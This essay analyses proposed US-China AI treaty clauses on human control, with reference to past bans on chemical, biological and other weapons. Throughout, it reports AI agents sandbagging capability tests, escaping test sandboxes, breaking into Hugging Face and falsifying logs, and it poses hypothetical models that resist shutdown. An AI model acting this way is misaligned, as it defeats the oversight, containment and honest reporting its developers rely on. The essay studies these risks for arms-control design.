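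The trade-off between transparency and security is sharper when inspectors test a model's abilities than when they count chips. An inspector who checks compute learns roughly how much training a developer has done, but not what the resulting model can do. In a cyber test, a Chinese inspector would watch an American model break into well-defended software and learn both how good the model was and which flaws it used.

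The agreement would also need a way to handle models that underperform on the tests. Inspectors could compare a model's score with those of other models that used similar compute and predict text equally well. If the score was far lower, the agreement could treat the model as over the threshold until the developer explained the gap. Inspectors could also train the model briefly on the tested task, which may bring out ability it had held back. Both remedies would sometimes stop harmless runs. Without them, a state could stay under the threshold by training its model to do badly on the tests, and Astra's sandbagging suggests that inspectors could not count on noticing this.

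### Passing one inspection and breaking the other rule

A government could pass every check in MIRI's draft while a machine held launch authority. The language model in the example above needs three chips, and the draft leaves clusters of up to 16 unmonitored. If the armed forces ran the model in a declared data centre instead, inspectors would see an existing model doing inference, which the draft allows. The chip register might show that a nuclear command had acquired a large cluster. That would suggest AI was taking on a larger role there, which the pledge permits as long as AI doesn't make the launch decision.

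Inspectors of launch systems would be just as unlikely to detect forbidden training. Even with access to every American and Chinese command post, they would see sensors, message software, officers and perhaps a copy of a commercial model trained two years earlier. They could not determine from these whether a company elsewhere in either country was conducting a 10^26 FLOP training run.

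## How earlier bans on use did or did not become bans on making

Governments first promised not to use poison gas or germs in war, and later promised not to make them. Other bans on use never became bans on making, and a few Cold War treaties limited the development of weapons by setting rules for tests. A pledge about launch authority could in principle lead to a limit on training in one of these ways, so it matters why some earlier agreements came to limit the making or development of weapons and others did not.

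### The Geneva Protocol

The Geneva Protocol of June 1925 bans "the use in war of asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and extends the ban to "bacteriological methods of warfare". It has no rule on developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons, so a state could hold large stocks of mustard gas and still comply. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reproduces the text in *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases* (1925).

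The parties to the Geneva Protocol agreed to be bound only "as between themselves". Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, explains that this made the Protocol a contract. If one party used gas, its victim could use gas in return, and no party was bound toward a state that had not joined. Many governments stated this in reservations when they ratified. The Protocol therefore worked as a promise not to use gas first. This gave states a reason to make gas weapons, because a right to retaliate is of little use without a stockpile.

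The drafters had considered limiting production. In 1920, military advisers to the League of Nations concluded that peacetime limits on making gas would not restrict its use in war, and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. René Viviani, a French delegate, replied in effect that a ban on use would fail unless it also stopped manufacture, which would be even harder for gas than for guns. At the 1925 conference on the arms trade, the United States first proposed restricting exports of gas. Countries without a chemical industry objected that this would leave them helpless against countries that had one, and Soviet Russia, which might have ignored any restriction, had stayed away. The delegates could not agree on restricting supply, so they settled for the rule on use.

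### Germ weapons

Negotiators at the Disarmament Conference of the 1930s tried and failed to ban the production and stockpiling of chemical and biological weapons. The breakthrough came from treating the two separately, as Britain proposed in July 1969, according to the U.S. Department of State's history of the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union wanted a single treaty for both, but the United States argued that they posed different problems. Armies had used chemical weapons in modern war, and many states kept them to deter others from using them again. Those states would not give them up without reliable assurance that nobody else was making them.

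On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon unconditionally renounced all methods of biological warfare, ordered the disposal of existing stocks and confined the American programme to defensive research. He renounced only the first use of chemical weapons. His advisers considered germ weapons slow and unpredictable, and a country with nuclear weapons did not need them for deterrence. A cheap weapon of mass destruction would also have helped weaker states most. Nixon gave up biological weapons before any treaty required it and asked for nothing in return. In March 1971 the Soviet Union accepted a treaty on biological weapons alone, and governments began signing it in April 1972.

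Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, each party undertakes "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" such weapons. This extends the prohibition to making them, and "never in any circumstances" removes the right to retaliate with them. The article does not mention use, which the Geneva Protocol already covered, or research, where defensive and offensive work can look the same. The convention now has 189 parties, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, whose page *Biological Weapons Convention* describes it as the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction.

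The convention had no inspectors. A party that suspected another could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. France abstained when the UN General Assembly voted on the text, partly because it considered the controls inadequate.

France turned out to be right, as the Soviet Union expanded its programme after signing, largely through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation founded around 1973. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military was responsible.

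The United States stopped making germ weapons because it no longer wanted them. The Soviet Union still wanted them and kept making them after signing the treaty. Downs and colleagues would have predicted this result from an agreement that required little change from one party and could not detect cheating by the other.

### The general purpose criterion

A ban on making poisons and germs could easily have shut down much of medicine and industry. The drafters avoided this with the general purpose criterion, which bans agents by their intended purpose instead of naming them. Zanders traces it to the League's technical committees after 1925. The Biological Weapons Convention applies it to agents and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 applies it to toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them:

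forbidden = toxic and not (permitted purpose and suitable type and suitable quantity).

Chlorine is lawful for treating water but not for filling artillery shells. Quantity also matters because peaceful needs are often small. A standard vial of botulinum toxin for cosmetic use contains about five billionths of a gram, so a clinic that kept a gram would have to explain why it needed enough for 200 million vials.

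The criterion also covers weapons invented after the treaty was written. Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents in secret, and none was on the chemical convention's lists when attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. It was still an illegal weapon because nobody could offer a permitted purpose for it. The parties added Novichok agents to the lists the following year.

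The criterion would forbid almost no AI training. The developer of a general-purpose model can truthfully say that it intends to sell the model to programmers, hospitals and schools, and a model for those customers is of the same type as one for a general staff. The quantity test fails too, because there is no known limit to how much ability peaceful customers can use. The criterion could forbid a system built solely to order nuclear launches, but such a system would not need to be a frontier model.

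A halt is also meant to prevent dangers that do not depend on anyone's purpose. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing them for lawful reasons. A rule that exempts peaceful purposes would exempt most of the training a halt is supposed to stop.

### Chemical weapons

The 1972 convention required its parties to keep negotiating about chemical weapons, which took another two decades. China had called the convention a "sham" because it left chemical weapons out. In the 1980s Iraq used gas extensively against Iran, which showed that the ban on use could fail. In 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, accepted inspections at short notice, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop production and destroy most of their stocks. President George H. W. Bush went further in May 1991, promising to give up the right to retaliate with gas once a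 treaty was in force and dropping a plan to keep 2% of the American stockpile. By then both countries had large stocks of ageing weapons that were expensive to store and neither expected to need.

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring and using chemical weapons under any circumstances. Its inspectors count both stocks and output. A state may hold at most one tonne in total of the agents with the fewest peaceful uses, such as sarin. A plant that makes a common industrial chemical such as phosgene must declare output above 30 tonnes a year, and can be inspected if its output exceeds 200 tonnes. Chemical companies helped design this system and supported the treaty, which left their ordinary business intact.

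In July 2023, the inspectors confirmed the destruction of the last declared stockpile, which was American. Syria went on using gas after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and Britain blames Russia for the Salisbury attack. But the large stocks are gone, and eliminating them required both inspections and governments willing to give them up.

### Environmental warfare

During the Vietnam War, American aircraft seeded clouds over Laos and Vietnam to lengthen the monsoon and flood supply routes. After the press exposed the operation, the US Senate passed a resolution in 1973 calling for a treaty against environmental modification as a weapon. The Senate also wanted to ban "any research or experimentation directed thereto" (Vöneky 2020, *Limiting the Misuse of the Environment during Peacetime and War*). A 1974 Soviet draft would have forbidden developing such techniques or preparing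 to use them.

The 1977 Environmental Modification Convention does not ban research or development. In Article I the parties undertake only "not to engage in military or any other hostile use", though Vöneky writes that the convention prohibits development as well. American defence officials wanted to keep tactical methods such as producing fog or rain, and the United States replaced the Soviet draft with a narrower text, which the Soviet Union then co-sponsored.

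Even some hostile uses remain lawful. According to ICRC (2026), the ban applies only if a use has a hostile purpose, causes destruction, damage or injury to another party, and has effects that are either widespread, long-lasting or severe. The negotiators defined widespread as several hundred square kilometres, long-lasting as months or about a season, and severe as serious or significant disruption or harm to human life, resources or other assets.

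A state may therefore research, build, test and keep the means to change the weather, even for war. It may cover an enemy airfield with fog for a morning, provided the fog does no serious harm. The treaty does not prohibit harm to states outside it or to the high seas, or anything a government does to its own territory. Most scholars also think the ban does not cover setting fire to oil wells, because that destroys something people built rather than manipulating a natural process.

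The ban on hostile use of weather modification did not become a wider ban because there was no distinct weapon to prohibit. Cloud seeding needs aircraft and silver iodide, which farmers and electricity companies also use to bring rain. No government had stocks to destroy or a programme large enough to frighten its rivals. Military value cannot have prevented a wider ban, because the techniques had little. They played no major role in military planning, according to a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), and in July 1972 the United States renounced the hostile use of climate modification even if it later proved feasible. The treaty, the Environmental Modification Convention, has fewer than 80 parties, and its last review conference met in 1992. When the UN Secretary-General tried to arrange another in 2013, fewer than the required ten states replied in favour.

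### Blinding lasers

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is part of a 1980 convention on conventional weapons that lets states add rules for new weapons. The ICRC campaigned for the protocol and describes its role in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. Article 1, reproduced in FAS's *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, makes it unlawful "to employ laser weapons specifically designed" to blind people permanently. The rule protects the naked eye and the eye behind ordinary glasses.

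The article also forbids transferring such weapons to anyone, but a state may still develop, make and keep them. It may also use lasers that dazzle people temporarily or destroy sensors. Article 3 exempts blinding that happens as a side effect of using lawful equipment, which would include a tank's rangefinder. Article 1 does not cover a weapon designed only to blind soldiers looking through binoculars, because their vision is enhanced.

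The ban on using blinding lasers seems to have discouraged production without forbidding it. The Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser in October 1995, the same month states adopted the protocol, and no army is known to have fielded blinding lasers on a large scale since. The ban probably worked because there is hardly any reason to make a laser designed to blind if it can't be used for that. A frontier model, by contrast, would lose almost none of its market if no government ever let it order a nuclear launch.

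Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic proposed the ban on blinding lasers as a model for banning autonomous weapons. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, replied that their report had failed to address crucial distinctions between the two kinds of weapon. The precedent fits general-purpose training even less well, since a trained model is not a weapon until somebody adapts it into one.

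### Treaties that began at a test

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could not see inside each other's laboratories, but they could observe missile flights and detect the seismic waves from underground explosions. Several of their agreements therefore limited weapons development at the testing stage, where the other side could detect it.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles. Article V forbade each side "to develop, test, or deploy" such defences at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate that "development" began when a side started field testing a prototype. Laboratory work remained lawful, partly because satellites could not have detected violations of a ban on it. The treaty also restricted tests of equipment built for other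 purposes. Neither side could test an ordinary air-defence missile "in an ABM mode", which meant, roughly, against a target that behaved like a long-range missile.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty drew a clear line at field testing, but some disputes remained. In 1985, President Ronald Reagan's administration claimed that the treaty allowed it to develop and test space-based defences if they relied on new physical principles, such as lasers. Congress opposed this reading, and President Bill Clinton's administration dropped it in 1993. The United States left the treaty in 2002, after deciding that it preferred building missile defences to limiting them.

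The SALT II agreement of 1979 limited missiles that carried several warheads, each with its own target. Nobody could see from above how many warheads were inside a missile in its silo, so the negotiators agreed on a counting rule. Once a side had flight-tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them. If a country owned 300 missiles of one type and had fitted only ten with multiple warheads, all 300 counted toward the limit.

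SALT II also capped the number of warheads on each existing type of land-based missile at the highest number tested on that type. The cap for the American Minuteman III was seven, though it normally carried three. Neither side could encrypt the data that a missile sent back during a test flight if this would impede verification. The US Senate never approved the treaty, but both countries more or less observed its loose limits until 1986.

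Bans on nuclear tests limit development in a similar way. A designer who cannot explode a new hydrogen bomb cannot be confident that it works. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them. It left underground tests lawful because seismographs could not always tell a small explosion from an earthquake, and the two superpowers disagreed about inspections. The United States wanted seven a year, and the Soviet Union offered at most three. Both countries conducted more tests after the treaty than before it.

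The comprehensive ban followed in 1996, after seismology had improved and the Cold War had ended. It prohibits any nuclear explosion but allows computer simulation and laboratory experiments. It has never entered into force. In *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, McNamara (2024) noted that the United States had not ratified it and wrote that Russia withdrew from it in 2023, but Russia only revoked its ratification and remained a signatory. A test ban is also a limited proxy for a ban on making weapons, since the United States dropped its first uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the design, because the mechanism was so simple.

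### Conditions for conversion

These cases suggest that a ban on use is more likely to become a ban on making when three conditions hold: the forbidden object can be separated from civilian technology, it has little military value to the states giving it up, and some stage of making it can be observed. The table gives a rough judgement for each agreement.

| Agreement | Separable object | Low military value | Observable stage | Result |
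|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1972 | By purpose | For Washington, not Moscow | Very little | Ban on making, which Moscow broke |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | By purpose and quantity | By about 1990 | Stocks and factories | Ban on making, with inspections |
| Environmental warfare, 1977 | No | Yes | Very little | Ban on some hostile uses |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Yes | Mostly | Very little | Ban on use and transfer |
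| Mobile missile defences, 1972 | Yes | Disputed | Field tests | Ban from field testing onward |
| Multiple warheads, 1979 | Yes | No | Flight tests | Cap on numbers |
| Nuclear tests, 1996 | Yes | No | Explosions | Not in force |

Seven agreements, sorted with hindsight, cannot prove a general rule. Still, only the chemical convention met all three conditions reasonably well, and it alone removed large existing arsenals under inspection. Governments agreed to ban germ weapons even without an observable stage, but its absence allowed one of them to cheat for about twenty years.

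General-purpose AI training doesn't produce a separate military product that a treaty could ban. MIRI's draft avoids this problem by limiting every large training run, but the biological and chemical weapons conventions both protected peaceful work. Article X of the biological convention requires the parties to avoid hampering one another's economic and technological development. Chemical companies could support a treaty that let them continue to sell chlorine. A halt would stop AI companies from making their main product, so they would have much less reason to help.

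The second condition also fails. Nixon could give up biological weapons because he had nuclear weapons, and Bush could give up chemical weapons because American conventional forces were so strong. Neither the United States nor China has a substitute for frontier models, and both expect large civilian benefits from them. This could change if the two governments came to believe that further training endangered them more than it helped, as in the training game when the shared danger outweighs the benefit of leading. Biological weapons partly fit that description, because an epidemic can spread back to the country that started it.

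Private ownership makes it even harder to turn a ban on use into a ban on making. McNamara points out that governments develop and guard nuclear weapons themselves, whereas private industry plays a much larger part in AI. Nixon could end the American biological weapons programme by giving orders to his own departments, but a president who wanted to end a training run would have to compel a company.

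The bans that expanded from use to making also continued to cover the same weapons. States first banned the use of germ and gas weapons, and later banned making them. Extending the human-control pledge in the same way would ban building or keeping machinery that can order a nuclear launch by itself. That agreement would be worthwhile, and it would meet the condition of low military value, since neither government seems to want such machinery. But both countries could comply fully while training larger models every year.

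Past cases suggest that a ban on use is unlikely to become a ban on making quickly. The Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons, but the convention against making biological weapons came 47 years later and the chemical one 68 years later. By contrast, OpenAI released Astra 27 days after it was unable to rule out Critical ability in the model.

### Model tests and flight tests

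The analogy supports a training halt most strongly on the condition that there be an observable stage. SALT II attached legal consequences to a demonstrated ability, whatever the owner intended, and a capability threshold works the same way. When Astra broke out of a hardened browser in a test, OpenAI tightened its safeguards without needing to know who might use that ability.

An equivalent counting rule for AI would treat every copy of a model as having a dangerous ability if the model shows it once, with any set of tools. A developer could not avoid this by arguing that its public version refuses such requests, just as a missile owner could not avoid the original rule by arguing that most of its missiles carried one warhead. The rule would suit AI especially well because a model's test results are a lower bound on what it can do.

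Like missile designers, AI developers depend on tests. A company can hardly carry out reinforcement learning without producing evidence of what the model can do. The ban on encrypting missile flight data is a useful precedent because rivals agreed to keep their test results readable to one another.

But foreign radars can track a missile over thousands of kilometres, while AI models are tested inside buildings, on computers that look the same from outside whether they are running a cyber test or answering customers. Inspectors would need the kind of access that American and Soviet negotiators designed their rules to avoid. A model may also deliberately underperform on a test without anyone having told it to, which a missile cannot do, although its designers can load it with fewer warheads than it could carry.

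A successful test also comes later in the making of a model than in the making of a missile force. The Soviet Union still needed years to build and deploy its missiles after a successful flight test, so the counting rule took effect before most of them existed. By the time a finished model is tested successfully, it is already on the developer's servers and can be copied quickly. If "development" began at the first test, as in Smith's reading of the ABM Treaty, a company could complete all of pretraining before any duty applied. Testing partly trained versions would make the duty apply earlier, but some abilities may not appear until reinforcement learning has begun and the model has tools to work with. A trigger based on tests could therefore stop further training and the next, larger run, but it would usually come too late to prevent the model that set it off.

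## Rewriting the pledge as a condition on training

If the human-control pledge developed the way the bans on chemical and biological weapons did, it would end as a ban on machinery that launches nuclear weapons by itself. Making it stop a training run would require an addition, which could be a broader principle, a certificate, a protected target or a rule about what models do during training. Each would produce a different clause. The sample clauses below are illustrations, and neither government has proposed any of them.

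The best way to test such clauses is to apply them to specific events. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council complained in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that there are still few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or worsen a war. Three hypothetical cases cover most of the relevant possibilities. In the first, a nuclear command uses a commercial model to help officers assess warnings, and the model recommends a launch during a crisis. In the second, a company is training a model for office work, and the model resists attempts to shut it down in tests. In the third, an agent (a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself) escapes its test environment during training and enters a network that carries early-warning radar data.

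### From a decision to a system

Illustrative clause: "Each party shall stop the training of any AI system that its developer cannot show to be under human control."

The reasoning behind it would be:

Premise 1: AI must stay under human control.

Premise 2: A system that nobody can show to be controllable is not under human control.

Premise 3: Training such a system breaks the principle, even if nobody ever puts it to use.

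Conclusion: The training must stop.

Rewriting the pledge as a condition on training changes what humans must control from a decision to a system, although the phrase "human control" makes the condition look like a stronger version of the pledge. A person controls a decision if it takes effect only when that person makes it, whereas controlling a system means being able to direct, correct and stop it, whatever it is doing.

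Neither kind of control implies the other. Suppose the Soviet Union had built Perimeter, its system for retaliating after a strike on the leadership, with an off switch but without the officers who made the final choice. Officials could have predicted its behaviour exactly, because it would have followed a few fixed conditions, and they could have turned it off at will, but people would no longer have made the launch decision. Conversely, a company could train a model that nobody can reliably direct or stop while the president's order still passes through human crews. The pledge would remain intact unless the model broke into the launch network.

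The general principle is therefore a separate promise, and needs separate evidence that governments have made it. Chinese officials came closest to making it in 2026. Besides Xi's remark in September about the development of AI, a defence ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, said in March that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control to avoid "technological runaway". He was answering a question about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* quotes a foreign ministry official, Li Chijiang, who made almost the same point about weapons at an international summit. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, repeated it in Geneva in June.

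Weapon systems are a broader category than the launch decision but much narrower than AI, and Beijing can choose which weapons count as "relevant". Jiang Bin was talking about what armies do with AI and did not mention training, although "runaway" suggests a fear of losing control over the technology itself.

The American wording has also broadened to cover AI as a whole. In a November speech, Scott Bessent said the two countries expected to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). However, sharing a practice does not oblige anyone to adopt it, and a test before release can take place after training has ended.

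These statements support the first premise, at least as a slogan, but not the other two, and China's behaviour counts against the third. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* reports that Beijing is unenthusiastic about jointly pacing AI development because it suspects that doing so could hold back Chinese AI. China also argues that safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, according to the Straits Times. A government with that view can hardly accept that its own slogan requires it to stop training.

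The word "show" in the clause is also ambiguous. If it means proving that a model will never resist its operators, nearly all frontier training would stop, because no developer could prove this about a frontier model. If an off switch is enough, as China's 2018 definition of autonomous weapons might suggest, nearly every model would pass.

Someone who favours the clause could reply that regulators face this choice all the time and settle it by deciding how much evidence is enough. Nobody proves that a medicine is harmless before doctors prescribe it. Developers could test shutdown in a similar way. If a model obeys in all of n independent tests, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below roughly

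3 / n.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the model's failure rate is probably below one in a thousand. If users interrupt the model a million times a day, that could still mean up to 1,000 failures a day, so the governments might insist on 3 million tests instead. The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, which is doubtful for a model that can distinguish between them.

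The reply shows that the clause could work, but it would work because the governments had agreed on a number and a test method. They would have to negotiate both from scratch, as they would for any other threshold. They would also have to decide when the duty begins, since nobody can demonstrate anything about a model before it exists. The obvious solution would be to require evidence at fixed points during the training run.

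This clause works best for the office model, because it targets resistance to shutdown and would stop the training run. It probably wouldn't affect the model that recommends a launch, which is under control as long as the officers can correct it and switch it off, even if its advice is terrible. For the agent in the warning network, the result depends on who sent it. If it got there by itself, its developer has lost control and must stop. If a military unit ordered it in, people were in control throughout, so the clause would not apply, even though the agent's act could look like the start of an attack.

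### A certificate for nuclear systems

A more modest clause would keep to nuclear weapons.

For example, a clause could read, "No party shall connect an AI model to a nuclear-related system until a national authority has certified that people will keep control of every decision to use nuclear weapons."

It rests on the existing pledge and two further premises. The first is that software around a decision can weaken human control over it, which the evidence on automation bias supports. The second is that examiners can detect this weakening by testing the whole arrangement before it goes live. That is plausible for ordinary conditions, though no exercise reproduces the fear and confusion of a real attack.

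Of the four clauses, this one comes closest to what specialists have asked for. Three weeks after the Lima meeting, Saltini and Pan (2024) argued in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that keeping a person in the process is not enough to manage AI in nuclear command. Su and Chernavski (2025) call for clear red lines on how much AI, and what type, states may build into nuclear and related systems, in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic, and thinks the two countries should also consider AI's possible benefits there. He proposes breaking nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps, identifying the risks at each, and then looking for red lines both sides can accept (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of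 Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*).

Using Sun's method, the examiners might start by listing the warning model's possible jobs, from sorting radar returns to estimating the chance of an attack and drafting options for the president. They might permit the sorting if officers can still see the raw returns, require a second source for the estimate, and forbid the drafting. If they allowed advice, they could run exercises with real officers and refuse the certificate if the officers followed wrong advice in more than, say, one exercise out of a thousand.

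All of this happens after training. If the authority refuses a certificate, the ministry leaves the model unconnected, and the developer loses one use of one product. It can still train the model further, sell it to hospitals and begin a larger training run the next day. A refusal might lead to more training, because a developer whose model failed for giving unreliable warnings would try to build a better one.

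Certification could plausibly affect training anyway. Aviation regulators inspect the factory as well as the aircraft, and a nuclear authority would have good reason to ask what data a developer used and whether anyone could have planted hidden behaviour in the weights. It might refuse any model whose developer had kept poor records. Those demands would be a condition on training for any company that wanted the certificate.

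Certification requirements would apply only to models intended for nuclear command. A developer that found the paperwork too burdensome could decline nuclear work and continue its largest training run. Governments could require certification for every frontier model, whatever its purpose, but they would then be licensing AI development in general, using nuclear command as a pretext.

The phrase "nuclear-related" needs a definition, but a broad one would not change this either. It could cover communications satellites and commercial cloud services. The authority would then have to approve many more connections, but it still would not be approving training runs.

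The clause would be hard to police even within its own limits. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) had to supplement official sources with technical, media and industry reports when it surveyed AI in the nuclear forces of China, India and the United States, because the governments had not made their positions clear. A rival could not easily tell whether a government had left a system off its list. The two authorities might also mean different things by the same certificate. SIPRI (2025) found little clarity on what states mean by "human control" or "human-in-the-loop". Jiang, in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, says researchers must study actual military uses before anyone can define "meaningful human control" in practice.

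Still, of the four clauses, only this one addresses the model that recommends a launch. The authority could refuse or withdraw the model's certificate, and the nuclear command would then have to disconnect it. The authority would not review the office model until a nuclear command wanted to install it, but the model's record in shutdown tests would then be an excellent reason to refuse. The clause fails in the third case because it binds the people who connect models to networks. Nobody connected the agent to the warning network, so nobody would have applied for a certificate.

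### Networks that AI must not attack

In September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, published two proposals as *Advancing human control of military AI*. A central concern of both was an AI intrusion into a nuclear network. Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University wrote the proposals. Both writers take part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

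The Straits Times reports that Sisson argues only humans should be able to authorize an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might be unable to tell an accident from an order. The newspaper also reports that Jiang would forbid AI to decide on nuclear use by itself or to attack nuclear command systems autonomously, and would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of meaningful human control, so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy.

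Sisson's rule has the same form as the Lima wording, extended from nuclear launches to cyberattacks. It reserves the decision for people, and as reported it would still let a human commander order an AI-enabled attack on a nuclear network. Jiang's red lines restrict what AI may do without human direction. Neither government has publicly endorsed either proposal. Both proposals leave a model's capabilities unrestricted, so a drafter who wanted to restrict training would have to go further.

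Illustrative clause: "Each party shall stop the training of any AI model that can break into a nuclear command network without human help."

The premises are that such a break-in could start a war by accident, that a model without the ability to break in cannot do so, and that evaluators can tell which models have that ability. The first is well supported. Xiao and colleagues warn that governments may increasingly mistake a system's failure for hostile intent. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, reports that Chinese experts are broadly worried about AI-enabled cyber threats to the survival of their country's nuclear forces, so Beijing would have its own reason to want protection. The second premise is true almost by definition.

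Unlike launch authority, the ability to break into a network is a property of the model, at least once the model has ordinary tools. It could therefore serve as a capability threshold. It is also among the easier abilities to test. OpenAI, for example, could see whether Astra's exploits worked.

The third premise is the difficult one, because a realistic test would need a faithful copy of a nuclear network, including its software, its ageing hardware and its links to other systems. A government that gave a company such a copy would be trusting the company with the network's weaknesses, and each time a model succeeded in the test, the result would be a working plan of attack. If one country wanted to test the other's models against its own network, it would have to hand over the copy or the other country would have to hand over the models, and neither seems at all likely.

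Each government could instead test its own companies' models on its own network, at a secret site, and announce only whether they had passed. The other government would have to take its word for the result. Beijing also fears what an American model could do to Chinese networks, and a test against American networks would show little about that.

Supporters of the clause might propose testing models on public stand-ins, such as hardened commercial systems or mock-ups with no secret parts. This idea has merit because a break-in usually has several stages, which evaluators can test separately. If a model succeeds half the time at each of five independent stages, the whole attack works about 3% of the time. At 80% per stage, it works 33% of the time, and at 95% per stage, it works 77% of the time. Scores on single stages could therefore give a warning while a complete attack was still unlikely.

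But outsiders do not know how many stages a real nuclear network has or how hard they are, and some parts may have no connection to the internet. The stand-in could be far too easy or far too hard, and only the secret test would reveal which. A government willing to accept that uncertainty could set the threshold low. It could use OpenAI's existing Critical threshold, which covers attacks on many kinds of well-defended critical systems. But if the two governments adopted that threshold, they would have a general limit on cyber ability, which Astra has already passed. The limit would not specifically measure the danger to nuclear networks, even though that danger would be a reason for adopting it.

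Both armed forces also have uses for a model that can break into a well-defended network. It can help them find and repair flaws in their own networks, and Sisson's rule presupposes that states will keep such tools, because it reserves the decision to attack for people.

Of the three cases, the clause best fits the agent that broke into the early-warning network. By breaking in, the agent has carried out the realistic test that no government would allow, and its training would stop. But this evidence comes only after the intrusion, and it can be misleading. An agent that got in with an exposed password would need very little ability, so its developer could argue that the model was still below the threshold. The office model's resistance to shutdown would not count unless the model could also break into networks, and recommending a launch requires no hacking.

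### Harmful acts during training

The fourth route avoids measuring ability and looks at what models actually do.

A condition on training could read: "If an AI model enters an outside system without permission during training or testing, its developer shall stop the run until the developer has shown that the model can no longer get out."

Until recently, a rule like this would have covered little, because a model that only predicted text during training could not harm anyone until somebody used it. Agents have closed much of that gap between training and harm. VOA reports that nearly 700 of them took part in the break-in at Hugging Face and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data.

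The clause therefore rests on three premises: training can itself cause harm outside the laboratory, nobody should let a machine take a consequential action that no person ordered, and stopping the run stops the action. The second premise comes recognisably from the pledge. It extends an idea about one decision to a large class of actions, without claiming that a model's intelligence is the offence.

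OpenAI has already done voluntarily more or less what the clause would require. Its September 2026 pause involved no capability threshold. It began because an agent had reached an outside chatbot from a supposedly offline environment, and it ended after the company removed the environment's live connection to the web.

The repair did not make the models any less capable, and the company did not have to promise that later ones would be no stronger. A rule on conduct demands containment, meaning that a developer must keep a model's actions inside the environment intended for it. The expected number of escapes in a run is

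N × a × e,

where N is the number of training episodes, a is the share of episodes in which the model tries to get out, and e is the chance that an attempt succeeds. With ten million episodes, an attempt in one of every 100,000 and a 1% success rate, the developer can expect one escape. It could make the next run ten times as long and still expect only one, provided that it cut the success rate to 0.1%. The rule would be satisfied by a much more capable model in a better container.

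Containment could eventually impose a ceiling on ability. Better models should be better at finding ways out, so a developer has to keep strengthening the container to stop e from rising. If models improve faster than containers do, the rule will repeatedly halt training and developers will be stuck at whatever level they can contain, which would be a sensible place to stop. But OpenAI resumed training after both of its 2026 pauses, the second time within two weeks, which suggests that containment has so far been a manageable engineering problem rather than a limit. A developer could also reduce the number of attempts by training the model not to make them.

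The incentives are more worrying, because a company that monitors its agents closely will find more violations than one that hardly looks, and so would have to stop more often. Reports from victims partly remedy this, since outsiders can notice an intrusion without access to the developer's data centre. Australia itself announced the breach of its health portal. No proposed capability test has that advantage. Relying on victims' reports would still be unwise, because a skilful intruder may leave no trace, and a victim who does find one may not know whose model was responsible.

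In the case of the agent in the early-warning network, the clause would stop the run until the developer had repaired the container. Nobody would need to decide whether the agent had been clever or lucky. If an armed force had deliberately used a finished agent against a foreign network, there would be no training run to stop. Just Security, an American law and policy forum, points out that the stakes could be much higher in state cyber operations than in the Hugging Face case, because a rogue agent might drag two countries into a military confrontation.

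The office model would not trigger the clause if it resisted shutdown entirely inside its test environment. A drafter could add resistance to shutdown as a second kind of forbidden conduct, but developers provoke bad behaviour in tests to study it, and a rule that stopped training every time they succeeded would discourage them from trying. The launch recommendation is not an intrusion, because the officers asked for it.

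### A report through the bilateral channel

In September, the United States and China agreed on an incident channel, the beginnings of a system for telling each other about harmful acts by AI. A more ambitious version of the conduct rule could use this channel.

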